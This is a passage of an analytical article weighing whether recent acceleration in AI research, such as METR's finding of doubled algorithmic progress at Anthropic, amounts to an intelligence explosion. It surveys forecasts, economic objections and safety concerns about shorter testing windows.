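Progress in AI had accelerated this much before 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models made a one-off jump when they appeared, then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The acceleration on Epoch's public index in 2024 was as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. If a doubling counts as an intelligence explosion, then one very nearly happened in 2024, though few people called it that.

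Anthropic chose its threshold for a different purpose, as an early warning. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Such a warning should come well before the dangerous event. Whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.0 therefore matters for Anthropic's commitments, much as a legal definition of AGI matters for a contract, even though the world looks nearly the same either way.

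### One doubling or many

The third definition is closest to Good's idea. It requires each gain to produce a larger one, so a single increase in pace is not enough. The table compares a company whose pace doubles once with one whose pace doubles every year. It measures progress by the number of years it would have taken at the old pace.

| Year | Doubles once: progress that year | Doubles once: total | Keeps doubling: progress that year | Keeps doubling: total |
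|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 62 |

The two companies are identical in the first year, when both make two years of progress, and METR's measurement covers only about a year. They would be easier to tell apart after a second year, when the first would have made four years of progress in total and the second six.

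Feedback could also be stronger than in the last two columns. If the pace doubled with every two years' worth of progress, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Something would have to stop this process, but perhaps not until the systems were far beyond human ability. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

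She also estimates how much AI must already be helping:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Only the second has sped up, so it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress grows with the square root of each. Doubling it without more computing power for experiments takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
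3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed keeps rising.
4. After several months of this, AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Her result is close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported, but the match means little because the polls are weak evidence and she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Her calculation also assumes that METR is right about the doubling and its cause.

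If Cotra's model is right, each doubling of the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much work. The next doubling would take about forty times the work researchers could do without AI, even if new ideas did not get harder to find. Employees reported twice the gain from the latest model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that increase would make algorithmic progress only about 40 percent faster, because in Cotra's model the pace grows with the square root of the work, and the square root of two is about 1.4.

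Whether the gains compound therefore depends on how quickly AI's help keeps growing. Two more increases of that size within a year would be enough for another doubling if ideas got no harder to find. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently. But one year of scores, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, can't show whether the pace is still increasing.

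The two accelerations since 2024 also don't show whether an intelligence explosion has begun. They could be early steps in a process that keeps speeding up, or two separate improvements, one from reasoning models and one from AI research assistants.

### Harder ideas and larger bills

In September, Naam wrote a guest post for Noahpinion arguing that no explosion was imminent. Smith summarises his reasons:

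- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, according to OpenAI's data.
- Returns diminish, so each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Further acceleration will require exponentially more computing power and money.
- There is no sign yet that progress has accelerated.

METR's report weakens the last point, at least for Anthropic. The first point is still plausible but less reassuring, because the report suggests that help with parts of the work can be enough to double the pace.

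Diminishing returns are the more serious objection. METR had considered them a reason to expect no marked acceleration. After investigating, it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Even without such a bottleneck, each step may still be harder than the last.

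Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make an economic version of the objection. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They conclude from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Rising costs don't by themselves prevent acceleration. If a company spends four times as much and progresses twice as fast, it has still accelerated, even though each unit of progress costs twice as much. But the acceleration can continue only as long as somebody pays for it. For the process to sustain itself, better models would have to bring in money, or reduce the cost of research, as fast as the bills grow.

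METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Ball also points out that AI assistants run on *inference* compute, the computing power used to operate finished models. Every leading AI company has increased this enormously since METR's baseline period. This doesn't contradict METR's claim that AI caused the acceleration, because the AI needs that computing power to do its work. But it makes the acceleration look more like hiring a great many assistants, which a company can do only as far as its money allows.

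Anthropic could separate the two effects by giving a new model and an older one the same inference budget and comparing how much each speeds up the same research. The improvement would come from better AI if the new model helped much more, and mostly from spending more on AI if the difference was small.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers the sceptics by comparing AI research to mathematics, where models went in about three years from failing at four-digit sums to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In both fields, he says, developers can check a model's answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. Once AI matches the best human researchers, each automated researcher would work around the clock at ten times human speed, doing about fifty times as much in a week as a person.

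Patel's comparison is strongest for the kind of task on which METR found the acceleration. It is weaker for deciding what to work on, since a researcher may wait months to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. More work also helps less when experiments have to wait for chips. Under Cotra's square-root rule, and without more computing power for experiments, fifty times as much work would make algorithmic progress about seven times as fast, which would still be a very large acceleration.

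### Why some readers are alarmed

Mowshowitz writes that the doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The report did not surprise him much, but it surprised others, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

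Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If he is right, Ball's strong recursion might be only about a year away. But the extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work already automated, and people probably gave AI the easiest parts first.

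Some of the alarm would remain even without an explosion. Rodriguez worries that there is less and less time to check that each generation of models is safe before it helps to build the next. This is a problem even if the pace doubles only once, because if a company used to have a year to test its models between one level of capability and the next, it now has six months. If the pace kept doubling, the company would soon have only weeks, so an explosion by the third definition would make an existing problem worse.

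Smith doubts that slowing down would help much in the worst case. If an explosion starts at a certain level of capability, halving the pace only delays it, for example from 2028 to 2030. The delay would still help if safety research made enough progress in the extra two years, but Smith doesn't estimate how much it could make.

### If the wider world does not explode

By the fourth definition, an explosion means rapid change outside the laboratory. The benchmark scores of one company's models are poor evidence of this, even if they are rising quickly, because a new medicine still has to go through trials and a firm that buys a better model still has to reorganise its work to benefit from it.

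In Noahpinion, Smith argues that people rely too much on models in which smoothly improving AI produces smoothly rising GDP. Usually, once a technology becomes useful enough to be worth adopting, productivity rises quickly in the places that adopt it, and then most of the gains have been made. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery, and describes the result as many small local singularities.

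Suppose an accounting firm can't use a system that gets more than one entry in a thousand wrong. If a model improves from 20 errors per thousand to 10, then 5, then 2, its error rate falls by 90%, but nothing changes at the firm. The next improvement, to 1 error per thousand, may change the whole office within months. The pace of change at the firm therefore doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

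Smith therefore doubts that people could easily tell an explosion from the rapid progress they already see. In three years, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to doing mathematics that no human had managed, and this did not count as an explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present steady pace. It may matter more to an accountant whether AI can do her job than whether it then improves at twice or a hundred times the old rate.
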